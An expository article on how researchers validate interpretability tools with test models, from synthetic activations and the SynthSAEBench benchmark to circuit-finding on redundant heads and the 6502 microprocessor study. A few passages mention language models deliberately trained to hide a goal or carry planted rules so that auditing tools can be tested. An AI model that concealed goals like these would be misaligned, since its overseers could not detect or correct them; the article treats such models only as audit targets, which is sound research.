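# Test models for validating interpretability tools, from synthetic data to full-scale language models

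## What interpretability tools claim, and why ordinary models cannot check them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its tools produce claims such as that a certain pattern of numbers represents a certain concept, or that a few components perform a certain task. A test model is a network, or an artificial stand-in for one, that researchers use to evaluate such a tool. To do this, they need to know the correct answer, called the ground truth, from a source other than the tool. Nobody has the ground truth for the language models and image classifiers in everyday use.

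### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, for example one that turns every negative number into zero. Training starts from random weights. It repeatedly measures how wrong the network's outputs are on example data and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers compute from an input, so they change with every input. A layer of *d* neurons yields *d* activations, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions.

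Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of activations, called the residual stream, for each word or word fragment in the text, and every layer adds its output to those values. If *h* is the list, a layer first computes *h′* = *h* + Attn(*h*) and then *h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*). The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, while the MLP part works on each position separately. Because both parts only add to the stream, researchers can ask what each contributed.

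A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often, researchers assume, as a direction in activation space. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that changing the activation pattern changes the related behaviour. For example, a language model has a feature for blue if its activations move along a particular direction whenever the text mentions the colour, and pushing them further along that direction makes the model write about blue things.

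Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Three features can share two dimensions as unit arrows 120 degrees apart. Each arrow then has a component of minus one half along each of the others, so a reading of one feature includes some interference from the other two. This does little harm as long as the three rarely occur together. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons with several meanings can arise even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

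A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train on another network's activations to try to separate overlapping features. It approximates each activation vector *h* as *Dz*, a weighted sum of learned directions called latents. The latents are the columns of *D*, and *z* lists how strongly each is present. In the standard version, training minimises ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes most entries of *z* to zero. At the word "Paris", an SAE might rewrite a vector of a thousand activations as one latent for French cities plus one for capitalised words. The latents are candidate features, but the training objective does not guarantee that they match the features the network uses.

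A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular computation. One well-studied circuit continues repeated text. Given the tokens A B C A B, an attention head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it. A later head uses this record to find the C that followed the first B, so the network predicts C again.

Researchers test whether a component matters through an intervention, in which they change an internal activation and observe the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of taking activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and inserting them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the inserted activations carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment does not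 test for information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's information, for example by setting its output to zero.

### Five kinds of answer

Tools differ in what they hand back, and therefore in what it would mean for them to be right.

An SAE returns a list of features for one point in a network. A correct list contains every feature the network uses there and no invented ones. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to predict a given concept from activations, so each probe tests for one possible feature. A probe can succeed by using information that is present in the activations but doesn't affect the network's output, so high accuracy is only weak evidence that the output depends on that concept.

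Other tools return a circuit, which is correct if the listed components do the computation and the remaining ones do not. Barez and colleagues measure this with two scores. Necessity is 1 − *M*(circuit ablated)/*M*(intact), and sufficiency is *M*(everything else ablated)/*M*(intact), where *M* is the network's performance on the task. A perfect circuit scores 1 on both. They write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, and that redundant pathways are one reason strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to reach. Both scores test only which components belong to the circuit, so a researcher can identify the right components and still be wrong about the algorithm they run.

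Attribution methods usually give each part of the input an importance score, shown as a heat map on a photograph or a number for each word of a prompt. The scores are right if they match how much the output depends on each part. Measuring that dependence requires a comparison with some other input, and the result can change with the input chosen. For example, greying out a patch of the photograph can give a different answer from blurring it.

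A few tools return a single number for the whole network. One example is the local learning coefficient, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. It roughly measures how complex the trained network is, based on how much the weights can change before the error rises. An estimate is correct if it equals the true value, but for almost every network of practical size, nobody can calculate the true value.

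The remaining kind of answer is a sentence about the network's behaviour. Researchers fine-tune a language model, often a copy of the one they are studying, to read activations and describe them in words. They may then ask it whether the model being studied has a hidden goal. The answer should be true, and it should come from the activations, because an answer inferred from the text of a conversation adds nothing to reading the conversation. Barez and colleagues cite work in which standard tests for these tools could be solved without access to the internals of the model being studied.

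### Why an ordinary network has no answer key

Developers design the training process, but nobody designs the abilities that come out of it, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. There is therefore no source code that shows how a model works. Its behaviour isn't enough to show this either, since two networks with identical outputs can arrive at them differently, one by a general rule and the other by a shortcut that happens to work on the test data. Intuition about the task is also unreliable. When researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2), it learned a method that they understood only in retrospect. The method was based on Fourier transforms and represented numbers as angles, whereas a person would have added and carried.

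Plausible explanations are easy to produce. Researchers often label a neuron or a direction by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues note that this method often yields sensible-looking labels even for arbitrarily chosen directions. In one experiment on BERT, an older language model, annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

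*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon into an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Under the standard analyses of the time, some regions of the salmon's brain appeared to predict social emotions. The counterpart in AI is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. According to the paper, attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible-looking explanations of such a network.

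Besides careless statistics, the paper also considers whether common interpretability questions are identifiable, meaning whether the evidence could single out one answer. If two different circuits explain every measurement equally well, there is no unique answer to which one is "the" circuit, and more data of the same kind will not produce one. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with an uncertainty, and testing it against explicit rival hypotheses.

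Ordinary networks do allow some checks. An explanation implies predictions about what an ablation will do, and a failed prediction counts against it. Researchers can also build a replacement part from their explanation and see whether the network still works, as one group did with the curve detectors of an image classifier. These checks are worth making, but they are better at refuting an explanation than confirming it. A successful prediction does not rule out rival explanations that predict the same thing, and no ablation will reveal a feature that an SAE missed if nobody suspects that the feature exists. Barez and colleagues argue that current evaluation practice puts more weight on how understandable an explanation is than on how faithful it is, and so rewards persuasive explanations.

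### The microprocessor study

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided it in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers understand at every level.

The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier project had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, which let researchers simulate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran three video games on the simulation, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, for ten seconds each, covering only startup and no actual play. The games stood in for an animal's behaviours, and a transistor switching from off to on stood in for a neuron firing.

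The correct answer is in any computer architecture textbook. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and an arithmetic unit. That unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked how close each analysis came to revealing this hierarchy.

The lesion experiment is the closest to interpretability practice because it is a form of ablation. The researchers forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Damage to 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, damage to 200 stopped two, and damage to 186 stopped exactly one; the other 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to one more transistor than the chip has.) Calling some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong even though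 the measurement is sound, because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding, that are not specific to any game.

Tuning curves were misleading in a similar way. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor fired against the brightness of the last pixel displayed, and a few transistors were strongly tuned to certain brightness levels. None of the five they showed is directly related to pixel brightness.

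Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, gave mixed results. It correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. But it also reported communication between two parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong, although they work independently, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall. Someone without the wiring diagram could not have known which results were correct.

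The remaining analyses found real structure that explained little:

- A clustering of the wiring around three registers picked out the transistors that store state, but it also suggested several "types" where the chip has one physical type.
- Pairs among 64 sampled transistors were almost uncorrelated while the group as a whole was far from independent, a pattern familiar from brain recordings.
- Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation.
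- Dimensionality reduction compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, some of which followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals exist, and knowing about them brings nobody much closer to how the chip adds two numbers.

Jonas and Kording are careful not to overgeneralize from this result. Brains differ from processors in many ways, and starting up three games uses only a narrow part of what the chip can do. Lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Another weakness is that they judged the methods against textbook understanding of the chip without a numerical score, and no method came near that understanding. When every method fails, it is hard to tell whether the methods are bad or the test is unreasonable. The study does show that researchers can confidently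 apply wrong labels even with complete access and practically unlimited data, which interpretability researchers also have.

Their recommendation was to try analysis methods on man-made systems with known workings before trusting them on brains. A games processor is too unlike a transformer to serve for most interpretability tools, so researchers in that field have made or chosen test models of their own. Six kinds are in use:

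- Synthetic activations are vectors that researchers generate by adding up directions of their own choosing, without running a network.
- Transformers built to run a known program get their weights either from a compiler, which translates a written program into a network, or from training under a constraint that makes the network implement a chosen circuit (a semi-synthetic model).
- Small trained networks learn in the ordinary way, on problems simple enough for mathematics to supply the answer.
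- Vision models with known cues are image classifiers whose training pictures contain a cue that researchers have tied to the correct label.
- Language models with a planted behaviour, or model organisms, are models that researchers deliberately train to do something specific, such as hiding a goal, so that others can try to find it.
- Ordinary language models come without ground truth, and researchers score tools on them by an indirect measure such as reconstruction error.

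## What makes a model a fair test case

Suppose an attribution method highlights the grass in a photograph of a dog. Either the method is wrong or the classifier relies on the grass, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that nobody can tell which from the heat map. A test model can settle the question, and how fairly it does so depends on eight properties.

### Ground truth at the level the tool reports

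To validate a tool, researchers need the correct answer to the exact question the tool answers. If a tool returns a circuit, for example, they cannot check whether the circuit is correct just by knowing which word of the prompt matters.

Knowing how the data work does not establish how a model trained on them works, though this is a common assumption. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the correct label from the features that influence the model's prediction. These can differ even in a model that makes no errors. An attribution method should report what influences the prediction, even if that is a coincidence in the training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on artificial pictures in which they had designed both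 the central objects and the objects at the edge to be relevant. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Scoring a correct heat map against the design of the pictures would have penalised it for leaving out the centre. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a similar mismatch in a small network trained on synthetic data.

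A network can also learn one class as a default. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes this problem for networks that classify graphs by which of two planted patterns they contain. Such a network can answer "A" whenever it doesn't find pattern B, so nothing present in a class A graph is the reason for that answer.

Ground truth can also be too general. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a test function that adds 0.5 sin(π*x*₁/2), 0.25 sin(π*x*₂/2) and 0.125 sin(π*x*₃/2), with each input between 0 and 1. The label depends on whether the sum exceeds 0.6. *x*₁ has the largest weight, but the sine curve is flat near its peak, so lowering *x*₁ from 1 to 0.99 changes the sum by only 0.00006, while lowering *x*₃ from 0.5 to 0.49 changes it by 0.0014. The weights are therefore the wrong ground truth for a tool that explains individual predictions.

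### One correct answer, or a list of them

A test model should have a single correct answer, or its makers should list every equally correct answer. Otherwise a tool can lose marks for finding a valid answer that the makers didn't think of.

A network might have two attention heads, A and B, that each output the same positive number *s*. The network outputs the larger of the two, max(A, B), which is *s*. Ablating either head by setting it to zero leaves the output at max(0, *s*), which is still *s*. A tool that ablates components one at a time and keeps those that change the output will therefore return an empty circuit, even though ablating both heads reduces the output to zero.

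Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built almost exactly this case, a one-layer transformer whose output is 1 as long as at least one of two heads is active. They tried three circuit-finding tools on it:

- EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others stay in place. It found neither head.
- ACDC tests connections in turn and leaves out for good any that seem unimportant. It dropped the head it tested first, after which the other became essential and stayed in.
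- EdgePruning learns which connections to keep. It also kept one head, and which one depended on its random starting values.

All three tools found both heads when Chen and colleagues reversed the procedure, starting with both heads ablated and restoring one at a time. Restoring either head raises the output from 0 to 1. But the reversed procedure misses heads in the opposite case, where the output needs both heads at once. Restoring one head then changes nothing, and the tools found only one head or neither.

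The correct circuit for max(A, B) depends on what the tool is meant to find. The empty circuit is always wrong, since the network outputs nothing without the two heads. The necessity and sufficiency scores that Barez and colleagues define help distinguish the others. The circuit {A} has a sufficiency of 1, because A alone produces the full output, but a necessity of 0, because B takes over when A is gone. The circuit {A, B} scores 1 on both. If the tool is meant to find the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour, either {A} or {B} is correct. If the goal is to find every component that carries the signal, or to switch the behaviour off, only {A, B} is correct. The makers of the test should choose the goal before anyone runs the tool.

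Redundancy of this kind is probably common in real models. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found that interchangeable connections almost always came from heads with the same function, which suggests that they are backups. They also ran each tool 30 times with different random seeds on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". EdgePruning circuits of 1,000 connections differed between runs by an average of about 90 more connections with ablation alone than with ablation and restoration combined. Some of those runs could be scored as wrong against an answer key with only one circuit because they included a different backup.

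Even a tiny network can have several explanations that fit it perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be checked. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. More than one algorithm also matched the network's internal states perfectly under intervention, each in several places. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats such a match as necessary for a valid interpretation, but cites Méloux and colleagues' argument that it is not sufficient.

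Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. One could instead require only that it predict the network's behaviour or let people control the network. A test can apply this standard by scoring predictions, but then it doesn't show whether the tool found the mechanism.

### An answer key that does not come from the tools

If researchers get the ground truth from a tool, that tool will score well whether or not it is right. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for this reason. Its makers designed it for LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to a network's responses around one input, and assumed that LIME's explanations were correct.

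Their own framework has a milder form of the same weakness. It defines the true importance of part *j* of an input as *g*ⱼ = *f*(**x**) − *f*(**x** without *j*), the change in the model's output when that part alone is missing. As they note, many attribution methods estimate importance with the same formula. A method that removes parts one at a time will therefore agree with the answer key even where both are misleading. If two parts of a picture are redundant in the way heads A and B are, both the method and the answer key will give each part a score of zero. The image version's training data include pictures with parts missing, so that an unfamiliar gap doesn't distort the model's output. That prevents one kind of artefact but doesn't help with redundancy, so the answer key is sound only as a measure of the effect of removing one part while everything else stays.

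### Resemblance in the respects the tool exploits

A test model has to share the properties of real models that the tool relies on, but it can differ in other ways. Sparse autoencoders rely on features being directions, with only a few active at once, so researchers can test them on synthetic vectors with that structure and no language model, as in the SynthSAEBench benchmark. The same vectors can't be used to test a circuit-finding tool, because it needs a network to analyze.

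Zhang and colleagues show that a test model can mislead if it lacks a relevant property of trained networks. To be sure of the ground truth, they set a network's weights by hand so that it counted pixels of certain colours and ignored all others. Trained networks, however, can respond unpredictably to inputs unlike their training data. Insertion, a popular way to score heat maps, creates such inputs because it adds pixels to an image in order of their claimed importance and measures the output along the way. On the hand-set network, Insertion's ranking of attribution methods had a correlation of 0.42 with the true ranking. When the researchers added channels that responded erratically to unfamiliar colours, the correlation fell to 0.02. Without those channels, the test would have made Insertion look considerably better than it is.

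### An answer that is hard to get without the tool

A tool's correct answer is weak evidence that the tool works if people could have got the answer just as easily by reading the prompt, asking the model or guessing. This matters most for white-box tools, which read a model's internals, because they are supposed to find what outputs don't show. Black-box tools use only inputs and outputs.

According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a tool can score well on some graph tests by just listing a node's nearest neighbours, although such a list gives no information about the network's reasoning. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of language models with planted decision rules, avoids a similar shortcut by training the rules into the weights, because a tool could read a rule placed in the prompt.

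Testers should also run a baseline that has the same number of queries but does not use the tool. Sharkey and colleagues go further and call for comparisons on real tasks that were not chosen to make the tool look good.

### Difficulty that separates good tools from bad

If every tool gets full marks, or all of them fall far short as in the microprocessor study, a test cannot rank them.

The remedy is to test at several levels of difficulty. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) planted a flaw in a dataset by making two columns carry the same information, and varied the share of affected rows from 10% to 90%. A program standing in for a human user had to judge from the explanations whether the flaw was present. With SHAP, an attribution method that divides a prediction among the inputs, the program's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 99.7% as the share increased. With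 LIME it stayed between 54% and 58%, about the same as when the program saw only the model's predictions. Explanations from a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, did no better than LIME at the 10% setting but averaged 84% at the middle setting, with a margin of 27 points either way. Testing only the 10% setting would have given no sign that these explanations could be useful.

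### Variants, and a low cost of repetition

Two networks can learn the same task differently if they start from different random weights, so a result on one network may be luck. A tool that works on half of all networks trained on a task has a 50% chance of passing a test on one of them, but only about a 3% chance of passing on all of five independent ones. Testing models of several sizes shows whether a tool still works as models grow. The training method matters too, as *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports for language models with planted behaviours, and a test on only one such model cannot show its effect.

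Variants are only useful if researchers have the compute to train and test them. Five seeds, three sizes, two training methods and four levels of difficulty make 120 models, and every new tool has to run on all of them. That is easy with networks that train in minutes, but it takes a great deal of compute with large language models. Sharkey and colleagues describe an ideal model organism, a standard network that the whole field studies, as biologists study fruit flies. Their criteria include low cost, several random seeds, open-source availability, similarity to many other systems, and a training process that others can repeat on open data. They write that the networks researchers have mostly used, such as GPT-2 and the small modular-addition transformer, meet only some of these criteria.

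### Why no model has all eight properties

The main conflict is between knowing a test model's mechanism for certain and having the model resemble the ones people want to understand. To be certain of a mechanism, researchers usually have to choose it themselves or restrict what the network can learn. The models people want to understand learned their mechanisms in training, without such restrictions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-set network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a proposal for a competition on frontier reasoning models, argues that the highly controlled settings of InterpBench (a set of semi-synthetic transformers) and two other benchmarks limit what they can contribute to understanding frontier models.

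The need to know the answer also conflicts with the need to hide it. Researchers can confirm that they have planted a behaviour in a language model because the model displays it, but then other people may be able to draw it out with ordinary questions. Realistic models also tend to be large, which makes variants expensive to produce.

Typical members of the six kinds compare as follows, though individual models can do better or worse.

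| Property | Synthetic activations | Transformers built to run a known program | Small trained networks | Vision models with known cues | Language models with a planted behaviour | Ordinary language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth at the tool's level | Features | Circuit, often the algorithm | Only what the mathematics covers | Cues, if the model uses them | Behaviour, rarely the mechanism | None |
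| Unique or fully listed answer | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes | Sometimes | For the behaviour only | No |
| Answer independent of the tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it comes from removing parts | Yes | No answer to compare |
| Resemblance to real models | Low | Low if compiled, higher if semi-synthetic | Ordinary training, tiny scale | High for image classifiers | High | Complete |
| Hard to answer without the tool | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Often not | Varies |
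| Adjustable difficulty | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Variants | Easy to make | Easy to make | Easy to make | Fairly easy to make | Costly | Few |
| Low cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Depends on size |

### What a failure and a pass are worth

Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness over a class of models. Let *F* be the class that an attribution method is claimed to cover, and let *M* measure how well the method's output for a model *f* matches the ground truth. The method is faithful at level γ if *M* ≥ γ for every *f* in *F*. A single model in *F* with *M* < γ refutes a claim of faithfulness, but even a thousand passes don't establish it, because *F* contains many more models. The refutation holds only if the test model belongs to *F*, so Zhang and colleagues gave their hand-set network a conventional architecture with 17 layers and 675,033 weights.

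Interpretability tools need to work on real models, not on every conceivable network, so a test result matters to the extent that it should change our expectations about real models. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 95% of the tools that work on real language models pass a simple test, and that 60% of the tools that don't work on them pass it too. A failure then divides the odds that a tool works by eight (0.05/0.40 = 1/8), while a pass multiplies them by only about 1.6 (0.95/0.60). *Pando* uses the same reasoning to argue that methods which struggle in a favourable, simplified setting are unlikely to succeed at real audits. A failure in a setting that satisfies the tool's own assumptions is therefore strong evidence against it. A working tool should be expected to pass there, but a pass is far from enough to show that a tool works on real models.

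This asymmetry is why it helps to test a tool in a range of settings. With the same figures, passing three unrelated tests would multiply the odds by about four. Passing three near-copies of one test would raise the odds little more than passing one, because a tool that passes one by luck or by a shortcut will probably pass the others. The settings should therefore have different weaknesses. For example, synthetic activations can show whether an SAE recovers known features, but testing whether those features matter to a computation requires a model that performs one.

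Failing the simple test counts against a tool only if working tools rarely fail it. If they fail as often as useless ones do, a failure is no evidence that a tool is useless. This could happen in at least three ways.

The test may break one of the tool's assumptions. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, compares an image with a baseline that is meant to contain no information. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it failed with a black baseline, a common default, and passed when the baseline matched the true background, a very dark grey. The choice of baseline caused the failure, not the method itself. The failure still matters to users because nobody knows the right baseline for an ordinary photograph.

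The difficulty may also have little effect in real models. All three circuit-finding tools missed at least one of two redundant heads in the toy transformer. On GPT-2 small, the circuits that ACDC and EdgePruning found by ablation alone reproduced the model's output about as well as the more complete circuits did, but EAP's were clearly worse. The toy failure therefore hardly matters for someone using ACDC or EdgePruning only to find a small circuit that imitates the model, but it matters a great deal for someone who wants to remove an ability, because cutting out the circuits found by ablation alone left more of the ability intact than cutting out the more complete ones.

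Finally, small models may work differently from large ones. Rai, Zhou and colleagues explain in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) that findings from toy models carry over only if similar features and circuits form in different models, which researchers call universality. Without universality, a tool that depends on some regularity of large networks could fail on every toy model and still be useful. Sharkey and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that work on toy models will favour methods that don't generalise to realistic settings.

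Defenders of a tool could excuse any failure by saying that the test model is only a toy. They should therefore have to identify which difference between the toy and a real model caused the failure, then change only that and show that the tool passes. Zhang and colleagues did this for integrated gradients by changing the baseline.

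## Synthetic activations with planted features

Synthetic activations are the simplest test model. Researchers generate millions of vectors from planted feature directions, train an SAE on the vectors alone, and check whether its latents point in those directions.

The idea of planting known features comes from the toy models of superposition that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. These tiny networks had to compress artificial inputs into fewer dimensions than the inputs had features. Because the researchers had defined the features, they could see where the network represented each one. Later work on SAEs often skipped the network and generated the compressed vectors directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) observe in *SynthSAEBench* that nearly all research on new SAE designs includes an experiment of this kind. They also find these experiments too small and too different from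 one another to compare designs. Some have fewer than ten features. Their benchmark is a much larger generator with one standard configuration.

### How the generator makes a vector

The generator first draws 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, each an arrow *d*ᵢ of length 1, and pushes them apart for 100 optimisation steps. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the usual measure of their overlap. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. After the optimisation, a direction has an average cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, ignoring the sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google, would overlap to about the same degree.

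The generator then determines which features are present, or "fire", in each vector. Feature *i* has a firing probability *p*ᵢ, which ranges from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. The generator draws a normally distributed number *g*ᵢ, and the feature fires if *g*ᵢ exceeds the threshold τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*ᵢ), the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*ᵢ. The threshold is 0.25 for the most common feature and 3.29 for the rarest. Using normal variables makes it easy to correlate features. Part of each *g*ᵢ comes from 25 random numbers that all features share, so features with similar weights on those numbers tend to fire together. Under the standard settings, the correlation between two features' *g* values is weak, typically around 0.05 or −0.05.

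A feature that fires gets a strength *c*ᵢ = ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢε), where ε is a standard normal variable and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The average strength μᵢ falls from 5 for common features to 4 for rare ones. A feature that doesn't fire has strength zero.

The generator then arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where each parent has four children and each tree has three levels below its root. A child can be active only if its parent is, and only one of the four siblings can be active at a time. For example, "dog" requires "animal" and excludes "bird". The generator also scales a child's strength in proportion to its parent's. If "animal" has an average strength of 5 but reaches 6 in one vector, a "dog" with a drawn strength of 4.5 ends up at 5.4. These rules would make children rarer than intended, so the generator raises their firing probabilities beforehand.

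The finished activation is the sum

*a* = Σ *c*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *b*,

where *b* is a constant vector of length 0.5. About 34 features are active in an average vector.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these vectors, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU. They chose far fewer latents than the 16,384 planted features because they expect SAEs on language models to have fewer latents than the model has features. An SAE of this width can recover at most about a quarter of the planted features, presumably the most common ones.

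### Scoring an SAE against the planted features

Explained variance measures how closely the SAE's reconstruction *â* matches the original activation *a*. The score is 1 − E‖*a* − *â*‖²/Var(*a*), so a perfect copy scores 1 and always outputting the average vector scores 0. Researchers can compute it without knowing the ground-truth features.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the latents point in the right directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, in whichever way gives the highest total cosine, and averages over the pairs:

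MCC = (1/min(*L*, *N*)) Σ |*w*ⱼ · *d*ᵢ|,

where *L* is the number of latents, *N* the number of features, and *w*ⱼ the direction of latent *j*, scaled to length 1. The score ignores the sign of each cosine.

Take three features in two dimensions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and an SAE with latents at 0, 120 and 130 degrees. It has found two features exactly and spent its last latent on a near copy of one of them. The cosines, without their signs, are:

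| | Feature at 0° | Feature at 120° | Feature at 240° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent at 0° | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Latent at 120° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Latent at 130° | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.34 |

If every latent were paired with its best match, the average would be above 0.99 and the missing feature would go unnoticed. With one-to-one pairing, keeping both exact matches leaves the 130° latent with the feature at 240°, for an average of (1 + 1 + 0.34)/3 = 0.78. Pairing the 130° latent with the feature at 120° and the 120° latent with the feature at 240° raises the average to (1 + 0.98 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83. None of the other four pairings does better, so the MCC is 0.83. The SAE scores this high despite missing a third of the features because even unrelated arrows have large cosines in two dimensions. In the benchmark's 768 dimensions, a latent pointing in a random direction would get only about 0.15.

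F1 measures whether a latent fires at the right times. The benchmark compares each latent with the feature closest to it in direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent fires, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). Suppose a latent fires on 100 vectors, 80 of which contain its feature, and the feature appears in 160 vectors altogether. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. Several latents can match the same feature, so the benchmark also reports uniqueness, the number of different features matched divided by the number of latents.

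### What five SAE designs recovered

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five designs, which differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents low:

- Standard SAEs pay a penalty for the total strength of their latents.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, below which it stays off.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep only the strongest latents across a batch of vectors, so the number can vary from vector to vector around a fixed average.
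- Matryoshka SAEs have to reconstruct the vector several times, here with their first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. This pushes general concepts into the early latents.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next.

Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* documentation gives the averages over five training runs. With 25 active latents per vector, about as many as there are active features among the 4,096 most common, they are:

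| Design | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.989 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.984 | 0.792 |
| Standard | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.898 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.835 |

Matryoshka SAEs recover the features best, but they reconstruct the vectors worse than every design except the standard one. Matching Pursuit has the best reconstruction and the worst F1, so choosing by explained variance alone would select the design whose latents detect features least reliably. The F1 scores vary by less than 0.005 between runs, so chance does not explain the differences between designs.

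With 20 active latents, though, JumpReLU and BatchTopK both rise to an F1 of 0.82, Matryoshka drops to 0.86, and BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC than Matryoshka (0.753 against 0.746). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think Matryoshka does worse here because some of its latents almost never fire.

To investigate Matching Pursuit, they kept the 16,384 features and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, since features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other designs reconstructed the vectors less well. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better, but its MCC and F1 fell. This is probably because the SAE chooses latents one after another, so it can use chance overlaps to reduce the remaining error, even with latents whose features are absent. Nobody could run this experiment on a language model, because it requires setting the amount of overlap and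 knowing the true features.

None of the five designs extracts all the information it could from the vectors. Probes trained on the correct labels reach an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, which shows that the information is there, although SAEs have a harder job because they train without labels. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a later attempt to close the gap, in which Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked overnight on new SAE designs and raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.95. After another day with occasional human input, it reached 0.97. In reply to comments on the post, the author suspected that many of the gains came from over-optimising for this one synthetic model and planned a set of models with different properties. Testing on varied models is the right precaution for any fixed benchmark that people can run as often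 as they like.

### Agreement with language models

Several of the results match earlier findings on language models. There, Matryoshka SAEs also do well on SAEBench, a collection of indirect tests, despite mediocre reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but scores poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well, and probes trained with labels beat SAE latents. Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision on both synthetic activations and language models.

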